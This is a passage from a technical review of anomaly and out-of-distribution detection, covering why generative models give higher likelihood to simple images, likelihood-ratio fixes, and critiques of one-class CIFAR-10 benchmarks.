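The second term is the volume factor from the change-of-variables formula. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the Gaussian term and much higher on the volume term. But when the researchers retrained Glow with a volume factor that was the same for every image, house numbers still scored higher overall, so the volume term alone does not explain the result.

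This simpler flow allowed some analysis. The average image is roughly the same in the two collections, so they expanded the log-likelihood around it and kept terms up to second order. The average advantage of the house numbers is then about

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's Gaussian, the $\alpha$s come from the network's weights for the three colour channels, and the numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN. Squares cannot be negative, so the house numbers win whatever the weights. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller spread. That accounts for the asymmetry, and it yields a prediction, which the researchers confirmed: fading pictures towards grey raises their likelihood.

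Variance cannot be the general cause, though. In a later paper, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) made two artificial collections, one of images in a single random colour and one of images in which every pixel was random. The variance of each pixel value is the same in both collections and higher than in CIFAR-10 (about 85 per colour channel against 59 to 68, on the formula's scale), so the formula would predict lower likelihoods for both than for CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.21 bits per dimension for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, 8.22 for the noise and only 0.25 for the plain colours, the fewest for any collection. The formula was derived for a flow with a constant volume factor, so this result doesn't refute it for such flows.

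Serrà and colleagues argued that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. They measured simplicity by the size of the file after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 across twelve collections. Ranking images by PNG size alone, which requires no training, gave an AUROC of 7.7% on house numbers, about as poor as Glow's 8.3%. Another of their experiments is weaker evidence, in which likelihood rose as they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks. Averaging also reduces the variance, so either simplicity or lower variance could explain the rise.

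Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered the typicality test from the previous section as a remedy for the reversal, since it treats unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version on single images, scoring each by how far its log-likelihood lay from the average. With Glow, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 84.5%, but on celebrity faces it fell from 62.1% to 45.8%. The test cannot detect a face whose likelihood is about the same as that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

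### What the networks learn about pixels

None of this says why a network trained on dogs and trucks should reward simplicity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a mechanism in the coupling layers from which Glow and a related flow, RealNVP, are built. Such a layer splits the pixels into two halves, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It passes one half through unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for each pixel in the other half, which becomes

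$$(x + t)\,e^{s}.$$

The log of the layer's volume factor is the sum of the $s$ values, so a large $s$ raises that term of the log-likelihood. It also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian term penalises large outputs. A large $s$ therefore raises the overall likelihood only where $-t$ nearly equals the pixel, which happens when the pixel can be predicted from its neighbours. In a flat patch of wall, that prediction is almost perfect. The researchers found that a RealNVP trained only on clothing did well at filling in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

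They then made this kind of prediction harder. Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image was not enough, because one layer learned to store information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it. Narrowing the networks inside the layers worked better. With a narrow enough bottleneck, a RealNVP trained on clothing gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

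*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the networks learn features common to all natural images. The researchers trained Glows separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a sister collection with other classes), SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge general collection. All four models ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Small Glows limited to patches of 8 by 8 pixels agreed with the full ones at above 0.95. The researchers also combined two photographs, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from the first and the positions of the waves from the second. A person sees the objects of the second photograph in the mixture, but the mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the first photograph and below 0.05 with that of the second.

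Their most telling experiment tests whether simple images cause the reversal on their own or only with certain architectures. They replaced Glow's convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods, with layers that connect every pixel to every other, and trained on clothing with digits as the anomalies. The AUROC rose from 15% to 81%. The digits were as simple as before, so simplicity produces the reversal only in combination with a network that tends to assign simple images high density. The new network was also a worse density model of clothing, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9.

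Coupling layers can't be the full explanation either, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders don't have them. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same strong dependence on complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

### Whether a better estimate would help

Perhaps the networks are wrong about the density of house numbers, and a better network would get it right. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that the reversal is to be expected from a misspecified model, and that the usual checks would not expose the misspecification. Researchers choose models by their likelihood on held-out normal data, but without knowing the entropy of the true distribution, they can't tell how far the best available likelihood is from the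 best possible one.

The error needed is also tiny. Mixing the SVHN-trained Glow into a perfect model of CIFAR-10 with a weight of $2^{-1020}$ would give house numbers at least the likelihood they had under the CIFAR-10 Glow. They would need at most 2.389 bits per dimension, which is 2.057 bits plus 1,020 bits spread over 3,072 values. On photographs of dogs and trucks, the difference between this mixture and the perfect model would be too small to measure. Yet the mixture would give house numbers much higher likelihoods than the photographs, because smooth images take so many fewer bits.

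Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of extra images, another density agrees with it on every training image and is as high as one likes on the extra ones. They draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the probability, and leave the density inside unchanged. They then move the remaining probability into tiny balls around the extra images. The two models have the same training likelihood but disagree about what is anomalous. Which kind of model training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well. Flows are able to tell the two image collections apart, since they learned to do so when the researchers trained them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other.

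Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that estimation error is a more plausible cause of the failure than the likelihood objective. The typical-set explanation assumes that the distribution that produced CIFAR-10 can also produce house numbers, though very rarely. If it cannot, their true density is zero and a perfect model would flag every one. *Resultant* (2024) sides with the critics of the typical-set hypothesis, but still calls the failure "challenging and unresolved".

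This seems to conflict with Le Lan and Dinh's argument that even a perfect density doesn't guarantee that anomalies will be detected, but the two arguments start from different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh rewrite the data on a different scale, which can change a positive density but leaves a density of zero at zero. Which argument applies therefore depends on whether the source of CIFAR-10 could ever have produced a house number, and a finite sample of photographs can't settle that. For anomalies that plainly could occur among the normal data, such as an odd breed of dog, even a perfect density estimate wouldn't determine which scale to use.

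### Subtracting a second model

Meanwhile, other researchers tried to correct the likelihood. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on DNA sequences from known bacterial classes and found that its likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, a crude statistic that can be similar in unrelated bacteria. In images, the likelihood depended in the same way on the number of black background pixels.

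They assume that an input consists of a background part and a meaningful part that are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model $p_\theta$ on the normal data.
2. Corrupt copies of the normal data by replacing each pixel or letter with a random other one at a fixed rate, usually between 10% and 20%, and train a second model $p_{\theta_0}$ of the same architecture on the copies. The corruption destroys objects and genetic motifs but leaves the crude statistics largely intact.
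3. Score each input by $\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$ and flag low values.

If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. Using this ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for detecting images of digits after training on clothing, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for detecting bacterial classes that scientists discovered after the training classes.

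Serrà and colleagues used a file compressor in place of a second network. A compressor that stores $x$ in $L(x)$ bits amounts to a probability model with $p_0(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, so subtracting $L(x)$ from the density model's bit count, $-\log_2 p(x)$, gives the same kind of log-likelihood ratio. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow model on 80 Million Tiny Images, continued training a copy on CIFAR-10, and subtracted one model's log-likelihood from the other's. All three groups tested CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers.

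| Second model | First model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 (Ren and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| FLIF file compressor (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| PNG file compressor (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| Glow trained on Tiny Images (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Glow | 8.8% | 93.9% |
| PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Glow | 8.8% | 16.6% |

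The last row used the same general images as the row above it but failed. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-like photographs far better than Glow does and house numbers only somewhat better, so subtracting its score makes the normal photographs look more anomalous. Subtraction can also harm a detector that already works. With house numbers as the normal class, subtracting PNG size lowered Schirrmeister and colleagues' AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 74.4%. They fairly object that Serrà and colleagues computed their scores on the photographs used for training, but the effect on house numbers looks small, since Schirrmeister and colleagues' own version with PNG reached 75.4%.

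The second model is what the previous section called the reference measure. Dividing by it makes the score independent of the scale, as with any ratio of densities, but someone has to choose what it contains. Ren and colleagues treated whatever survives random corruption as background, which the ratio is designed to ignore. For a laboratory worried about contamination by an organism with an unusual share of G and C, that background would be the warning sign. Ren and colleagues also used sample anomalies to set the corruption rate, greyed CIFAR-10 photographs in one case and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 in another. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods relying on perturbed inputs fail on certain kinds of outlier.

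Using a model trained on Tiny Images as the second model assumes that anomalies look like pictures from the internet. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this on brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as normal and three other types as anomalies. The plain likelihood scored 53.3%, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 68.3%, and the ratio to a model trained on all four types, including the anomalies, 78.3%.

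They also offer a fix that needs no second model. Glow splits off parts of its output at three scales, and the last scale mostly encodes overall shape. Using only that scale's contribution to the likelihood raised the AUROC on house numbers from 8.8% to 92.9%. This fix still depends on a person's choice of which scales to discard. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. This gave an AUROC of 73% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and the preference for objects came from ImageNet's labels.

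House numbers are also easy to detect as anomalies. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that a simple test of the correlations between pixels, which uses no information about objects, often separates the usual pairs of image collections. CIFAR-100 is a better check because its photographs differ from those in CIFAR-10 only in their subjects. On CIFAR-100, the ratio to Tiny Images reached only 66.8%, up from 51.7%.

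### The critique of 2025

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) generalized the complaint in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data, usually for a classifier trained on labeled classes. A user wants to know how probable it is that an input came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, that depends on $p(x \mid \text{other})/p(x)$, but a density model supplies only $p(x)$.

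In their simplest example, normal data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the normal distribution perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower density to larger values across the range of the data, so it ranks larger values as more anomalous. That is the best possible ranking here, with an AUROC of about 92.1%.

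They found something similar in trained models. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the estimated covariances step by step with a trivial one. Detection improved at every step. Among RealNVPs of different sizes trained on faces, those with better likelihoods were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10. These results weaken the hope that better density models alone will solve the problem. Someone who blames estimation error could still reply that one Gaussian per class is a crude model of the features at any setting, so the Gaussian experiment compares bad estimates with worse ones.

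Detectors built on classifiers also miss some anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to detect dogs as anomalies. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the training had not required features that separate cats from dogs. Methods that flag inputs on which the classifier is uncertain can also flag normal photographs, because some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and the classifier is rightly uncertain about the label. Selecting only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of one standard method by more than ten points on average, but finding them required examples of the anomalies, and directions selected for one set of anomalies worsened detection of others.

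Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified, "with no easy fix", though they grant that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their evidence is strongest against detectors whose builders know nothing about the anomalies to come, and *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), the physics paper from the previous section, is similarly cautious about outlier detection. Serrà and colleagues' score using the FLIF compressor is a partial exception. It needed no sample anomalies and did well on house numbers, but it reached only 73.6% on CIFAR-100. *Resultant* left open why the networks make this particular mistake, but that is a separate question, and a better theory of it would not tell a user what to flag.

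The most direct fix is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The detector caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

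## One kind of object as the normal class

Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that treating one whole dataset as normal and another as anomalous undermines a test, because a detector can score well on each dataset's quirks of selection and processing alone. For example, pixel statistics are enough to tell house numbers from photographs of animals. Researchers had been testing detectors trained on CIFAR-10, which shows single objects in the foreground, against random noise, house numbers, pictures of scenes, and shrunken photographs from other collections.

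To show how little such tests require, Ahmed and Courville built a deliberately trivial detector. For each colour channel, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the brightness of CIFAR-10 pixels. The model ignores how pixels are arranged, so shuffling the pixels in a picture of a dog doesn't change its score. They evaluated the detector by average precision. This metric ranks the test images from most to least anomalous, calculates at each true anomaly what share of the images ranked so far are anomalies, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random one gives roughly the share of anomalies in the test set.

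| Anomalies, with CIFAR-10 as normal | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet objects, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet objects, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
| One CIFAR-10 class, with the other nine as normal | 11.2% |

This did about as well as recently published methods on every whole-dataset test except the cropped scenes. Those scenes are mostly patches of uniform colour, and Ahmed and Courville attributed the failure to the effect Nalisnick and colleagues had described, in which smooth images get a high likelihood. Simply measuring how much edge an image contains brought that score to about 87.5%. In the last row, one test image in ten is an anomaly, so 11.2% is hardly better than a random ranking.

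Some of the quirks were mistakes. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that the standard resized images of scenes and objects contained artefacts from faulty resizing. On their corrected versions, the AUROC of an existing detector fell from 89.2% to 77.7% for the scenes and from 90.5% to 83.2% for the objects.

### A bed in a kitchen

Ahmed and Courville's main criticism is that out-of-distribution detection means little until somebody states the context, because only the context determines which differences matter. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes. But a program that recognises objects should identify the bed as confidently as it would in a bedroom, and if it doesn't, it is biased towards beds in bedrooms.

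They choose object recognition as the context, so differences in cameras or image compression should have no effect, while a new kind of object should raise an alarm. They go too far in presenting this as what realistic applications need in general, since the camera repair shop in the first section needs the reverse. But they state their choice and build a test that fits it.

In this test, a classifier was trained on nine labelled CIFAR-10 classes and the tenth was treated as the anomaly, with each class held out in turn. Normal and anomalous images now come from the same collection, so they share most of its quirks. A harder version used groups of related ImageNet classes (hounds, cars, colubrid snakes, spiders and fungi) and held out one member at a time, for example the black widow among six kinds of spider. An image was scored as more anomalous when the classifier gave a lower probability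 to its most likely class.

They suspected that ordinary classifiers would do badly, since a network that has only one furry animal to recognise can rely on fur and ignore shape. To encourage attention to shape, they also trained the same network to predict how far an image had been rotated.

| Classes | Random ranking | Classifier alone | With the rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
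| STL-10 (a similar collection with larger images) | 10% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The rotation task clearly helped on the two general collections but only slightly on the fine-grained groups. All of these results are well below the 99% that a pixel histogram could reach on the old tests. Scores on CIFAR-10 also varied widely depending on which class was the anomaly. Without the rotation task, the classifier scored 49.1% for deer but only 14.1% for automobiles, perhaps because it confidently classified them as trucks.

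Ahmed and Courville also warn that better classification doesn't necessarily improve detection. Blanking out a random square near the centre of the training images raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision in detection fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. The fall is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so the result shows that accuracy rose without improving detection, but not that the blanking harmed detection.

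Even this test has quirks. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in somebody's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could flag the hand rather than the snake. Ahmed and Courville recommend averaging over many held-out classes so that no single quirk decides the result.

### Five thousand dogs

In the hold-out test, the network can learn much about what kind of difference counts from the labels on the nine normal classes. The most common test of one-class learners, according to Hojjati and colleagues, provides no such labels. One CIFAR-10 class, say dogs, is normal, and the learner trains only on its 5,000 training photographs. The test set contains 1,000 new dogs and 9,000 images from the other nine classes. Researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and report the mean AUROC.

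This CIFAR-10 benchmark implicitly defines an anomaly as any image labeled with a class other than the normal one. If dogs are the normal class, a dog photographed from an odd angle or in bad light is still normal, and a perfect detector must give it a lower anomaly score than every cat.

Ahmed and Courville discourage the setup for other reasons. It uses a dataset built for telling ten kinds of object apart, and it doesn't match the situations in which people need one-class learners. They say the anomalies in those situations are usually subtle variations of the same object, whereas a frog among trucks belongs to a very distinct category.

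Park, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, criticize using one kind of object as the normal class because real normal data often include many kinds. They merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, things and living beings, and used one group as normal and the other as anomalous. Five one-class methods scored between 51% and 65% with things as normal, and between 53% and 68% with living beings as normal. Their own method, which first sorts the normal images into clusters and then trains a classifier on the clusters, reached 74.9% and 72.8%. The usual benchmark avoids this difficulty because somebody has already sorted the normal data by object.

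Early methods still scored poorly on this test. A one-class SVM on raw pixels averaged 62.0%, even with its settings tuned on the test labels, and the deep one-class classifier averaged 64.8%. The large gains came from training the network to perform a task on the normal images, such as dogs.

### Predicting how an image was altered

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, turned the one-class problem into an ordinary classification problem with labels that cost nothing. Their method has four steps:

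1. List 72 ways of altering an image, by combining a mirror flip or none, nine shifts and four rotations. One of the 72 leaves the image as it is.
2. Apply all 72 to every normal photograph and label each result with the number of the alteration. Five thousand dogs become 360,000 labelled images.
3. Train a network to predict the number from the altered image.
4. Alter a new image in all 72 ways, and check how well the network identifies each alteration.

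The simplest version of the score is

$$n(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72} y_j\big(T_j(x)\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the $j$-th alteration and $y_j$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A low value means an anomaly. (The full version also models how the probabilities are spread over the wrong answers, and does slightly better.) To tell that a dog is upside down, a network needs features such as the position of its legs and head. On a picture of a ship those features are missing or misleading, and the network makes more mistakes.

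The mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 rose to 86.0%. Automobiles reached 95.7% and horses 95.5%, but cats reached only 72.4%. Airplanes, at 74.7%, did no better than with a one-class SVM on features from an autoencoder. Golan and El-Yaniv also altered an image of a handwritten 0 step by step to raise its score under a network trained on 3s. The 0 came to look like a 3, which is good evidence that the network had learned something specific to 3s.

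They then ran three small experiments on handwritten digits, each with only two alterations to tell apart.

| Normal digit | Anomaly | The network distinguishes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | An image from its mirror image | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | An image from its mirror image | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | An image from a copy shifted by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so a network trained on 8s learns almost nothing from the flip task and is little use for finding 3s. A 3 looks quite different in a mirror, so a network trained on 3s learns the task easily, and the 8s can be detected because it fails on them. The third experiment uses the same normal data and anomalies as the first and changes only the training task, yet most of the 3s, which were nearly undetectable before, are now detected. It is less clear why the shift task works so well, because a centred 3 is as easy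 to tell from a shifted 3 as a centred 8 is from a shifted 8. Golan and El-Yaniv leave a theory of their alterations to future work.

Rotation has the same limitation as the flip when the object has no upright position. If a camera looks straight down at washers on a conveyor belt, a washer turned by 90 degrees looks like any other washer, so a network trained to predict the rotation can only guess. Its score would be of very little use for deciding whether a new object is a washer.

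Golan and El-Yaniv chose the alterations partly by trial and error. They also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the contrast curve, but dropped these because they lowered performance. They report performance as AUROC against labelled anomalies. If they judged the discarded alterations the same way, the other nine classes had some influence on a method that trains on only one.

### Copies that count as the same and copies that count as different

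Tack and colleagues started from contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing altered copies of images. The program makes two copies of every photograph in a batch, each with a random crop, perhaps a mirror flip, and random changes of colour, sometimes to grey. The network turns every copy $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$. For one copy and its partner, with lists $z_1$ and $z_2$, the training loss is

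$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar lists. The loss is small when the lists for the two copies of one photograph point in the same direction and the lists for other photographs point in other directions. The network therefore learns to ignore whatever differs between partners, which here is framing, left-right orientation and colour.

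Their addition, called CSI, was to treat some alterations as creating a new image. Each photograph enters the batch four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the loss pushes the four versions apart as if they were photographs of different things. A small extra classifier also learns to predict the rotation, much as in Golan and El-Yaniv's method. A new image then gets the normality score

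$$\max_m \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

the similarity to its nearest training image $x_m$ times the length of its own list. The length matters because training tends to lengthen the lists of normal images. Tack and colleagues compute this for all four rotations and add the results to the output of the rotation classifier.

The mean AUROC was 94.3%, against 90.1% for the best earlier method that used no outside anomalies. The AUROC rose to 86.4% with cats as the normal class and to 89.9% with airplanes. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal, the method separated house numbers from them with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 8.3% for Glow's likelihood.

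Tack and colleagues also tested treating the same alteration as normal and as anomalous. Contrastive learning without rotation or any other extra alteration scored 87.9%. The first column of figures below shows how well that plain detector told altered photographs from unaltered ones.

| Alteration | Detectable by the plain method | Benchmark score if taught as "same" | Benchmark score if taught as "different" |
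|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

On the same photographs, the score differs by nearly 18 points depending on whether the network is trained to ignore rotation or to detect it. The alterations it is trained to ignore matter just as much. Without random crops, the score fell to 55.7%, close to guessing.

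They propose teaching the detector to treat as different the alterations that the plain detector spots most easily. This rule needs only normal images, so it is a real advance on trial and error. Here it picks out the best two alterations, but it doesn't rank the other four correctly. It also assumes that future anomalies will resemble strongly altered normal images, an assumption that happens to suit this benchmark.

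Teaching the detector that rotated images are different works less well on other data. Tack and colleagues took a collection of textures as normal and images of textiles as anomalies. A texture has no upright position, and teaching rotation as different made the plain method worse, while teaching noise as different made it better. They conclude that the right alteration depends on the dataset, and it arguably depends on the anomalies too. Someone inspecting those textures for sensor grain would want the detector to treat noise as different, but someone using an old camera would want it to treat noise as normal.

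Training a network to treat altered copies of an image as the same sets a limit that more training cannot remove. Suppose a warehouse trains a contrastive detector on photographs of right shoes, all pointing the same way, and wants to catch left shoes. Because the network learns to treat mirror images as the same, a left shoe, which is nearly the mirror image of a right one, ends up close to the right shoes and passes as normal. Tack and colleagues also average the score over random alterations of the new image, including flips, which removes much of any remaining difference. Golan and El-Yaniv's network, which is trained to tell flipped images from unflipped ones, would probably mistake an unaltered left shoe for a flipped right one and flag it. CIFAR-10 cannot show this difference between the two methods because its cars and horses face both ways.

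### Features from another task

Both methods choose a training task in the hope that it will teach the network to recognise objects. Deecke, Ruff and colleagues call many such tasks rather ad hoc in *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2021). They argue that the most promising way to detect unforeseen anomalies is to reuse features from a network that has already learned to recognise many kinds of object.

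They first ran the same one-class SVM on the features from each layer of a small three-layer network. When the network had learned by predicting alterations, the third layer scored about the same as the second (4.63% above chance against 4.60%), which they took as a sign that the features were mainly low-level. With transferred features, the third layer did better than the second (6.72% against 5.48%). All of these scores are barely above chance, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

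The full method starts from a network trained to classify ImageNet, with weights $\theta_0$, and continues training it by minimising

$$L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + L_{\text{auxiliary}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

The first two terms train the network to distinguish normal images from auxiliary images that stand in for anomalies. The last term penalises every weight for moving away from its starting value. Deecke and colleagues call this an explicit inductive bias. Without it, the network tends to lose features it doesn't need during training. For example, if all the normal objects are small, the network may have no use for a feature that records size until a large object appears.

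To test this, they used MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm holding an object whose colour, shape and size vary separately. The normal class was a small red cone. They then changed one property at a time and trained four detectors, all starting from the same ImageNet weights. The table gives the AUROC.

| Change to the small red cone | No auxiliary images | Auxiliary images, no penalty | Pretrained layers frozen, small corrections learned | Auxiliary images and penalty |
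|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red to blue | 11.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cone to cube | 12.3% | 58.1% | 70.5% | 98.6% |
| Small to large | 9.9% | 17.7% | 43.8% | 88.1% |

When trained on red cones alone, the network rated blue cones as more normal than red ones. The auxiliary images included white, green, brown and olive objects but no blue ones, and that was enough to teach the network to treat a colour other than red as a sign of an anomaly. Keeping the weights close to their starting values accounts for most of the success on shape and size.

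In a second experiment on the same photographs, cones are normal and cubes are anomalous, whatever their colour. The normal data at first contain only red cones. A good detector now has to accept a blue cone, which it had to flag in the first experiment. The method with the penalty handled unfamiliar colours best, and its advantage was largest when the normal data had few of them. The auxiliary images in this experiment included other shapes but never other colours. The detector starts from red cones in both experiments, so whether a blue cone counts as an anomaly depends largely on what the researchers put into the auxiliary set.

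On Ahmed and Courville's hold-out test, Deecke and colleagues report an average precision of 74.6%, against 41.6% for Ahmed and Courville's best version. The transferred features account for only part of the gain. The same loss reached 60.3% without pretraining and 64.9% with pretraining but no penalty, and adding the penalty raised it to 74.6%. The two papers' results are not strictly comparable, because Ahmed and Courville used a different network and no auxiliary images. On STL-10, the same three setups gave 32.9%, 38.6% and 49.5%.

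These anomalies may also not be entirely unseen. Ahmed and Courville had pointed out that TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, shares dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore learned from labels to tell most of the benchmark's anomalies from its normal class before it is given any normal photographs. This is a good way to build a detector for new kinds of object, but the definition of an anomaly then comes from ImageNet's labels, since the 5,000 dog photographs don't settle it. These results don't show that the same features would suit someone who cares about pose or background.

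### Scores near the ceiling

The table shows mean AUROCs on CIFAR-10. Its scores for the hold-out test, where nine classes are normal, are the ones Deecke and colleagues list.

| Detector | What it uses besides the normal photographs | One class normal | Nine classes normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM on pixels | Settings tuned on the test answers | 62.0% | |
| Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) | A choice of 72 alterations | 86.0% | 61.7% |
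| Nearest neighbour on fixed pretrained features (2020) | ImageNet labels | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| Tack and colleagues (2020) | A choice of "same" and "different" alterations | 94.3% | |
| Deecke and colleagues (2021) | ImageNet labels and auxiliary images | 99.1% | 95.1% |

By 2021, the one-class benchmark had less than one point left to gain. The two detectors in the middle of the range lose more than 20 points when nine classes are normal, which supports Ahmed and Courville's view that testing one class against the rest is easier and less informative. Even the 99.1% depends on well-chosen auxiliary images. It fell to 79.8% when Deecke and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-100 photographs with images of house numbers.

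Very simple methods can also get a high average, which is the central point of *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper's example is a detector called Quantiles, which takes the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of each feature in the normal data and scores an input by the share of its features that fall outside their ranges. On ADBench, a large collection of datasets from different applications, Quantiles had the second-best average rank of five methods, slightly ahead of the one-class SVM, the deep one-class classifier and a method that, like Golan and El-Yaniv's, learns to predict transformations. None of the differences between Quantiles and the others was statistically significant. Yet Quantiles cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the point's coordinates is within its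 normal range.

Röchner and colleagues blame the averaging. A method may be by far the best for one type of anomaly and poor for the rest, and a single ranking over dissimilar datasets hides this. They want researchers to group applications into scenarios that share properties such as the type of data, the type of anomaly, the time available and how serious misses are compared with false alarms. Experts in each field would describe their needs in terms of these properties. For example, intensive-care monitoring would be a scenario that requires real-time processing and few missed events.

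This would improve on a single average over everything, but their starting list of properties, which they expect to extend, omits the one this benchmark depends on, which is whether a difference in pose or colour should count as an anomaly. The list's anomaly types (global, local, clustered and contextual) describe only how anomalies lie relative to other data. A test for frogs among cats and a test for upside-down cats among upright ones could therefore fall into the same scenario, although a detector that flags every upside-down cat would do well on the second test and raise false alarms on the first.

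## Several detectors with similar scores and different grounds

A detector's benchmark average may not show which anomalies it finds. Even on a single dataset, a high score may not show which part of the input caused the detector to flag it. If one inspector rejects a bottle because it is cracked and another rejects it because its label is crooked, counting rejected bottles gives both inspectors the same score.

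Researchers call a right answer on the wrong grounds a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures by the people around him. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in one-class learners.

### Three detectors and the pixels behind their scores

They compared a kernel density estimate, an autoencoder and a deep one-class classifier on two collections. MNIST-C contains the damaged digits from the first section. MVTec contains photographs of fifteen kinds of factory product and material, with only intact items for training. Both collections record which pixels the damage affects. The deep classifier used features from networks trained on other images, and the researchers tuned one of its settings on a validation set that contained some anomalies.

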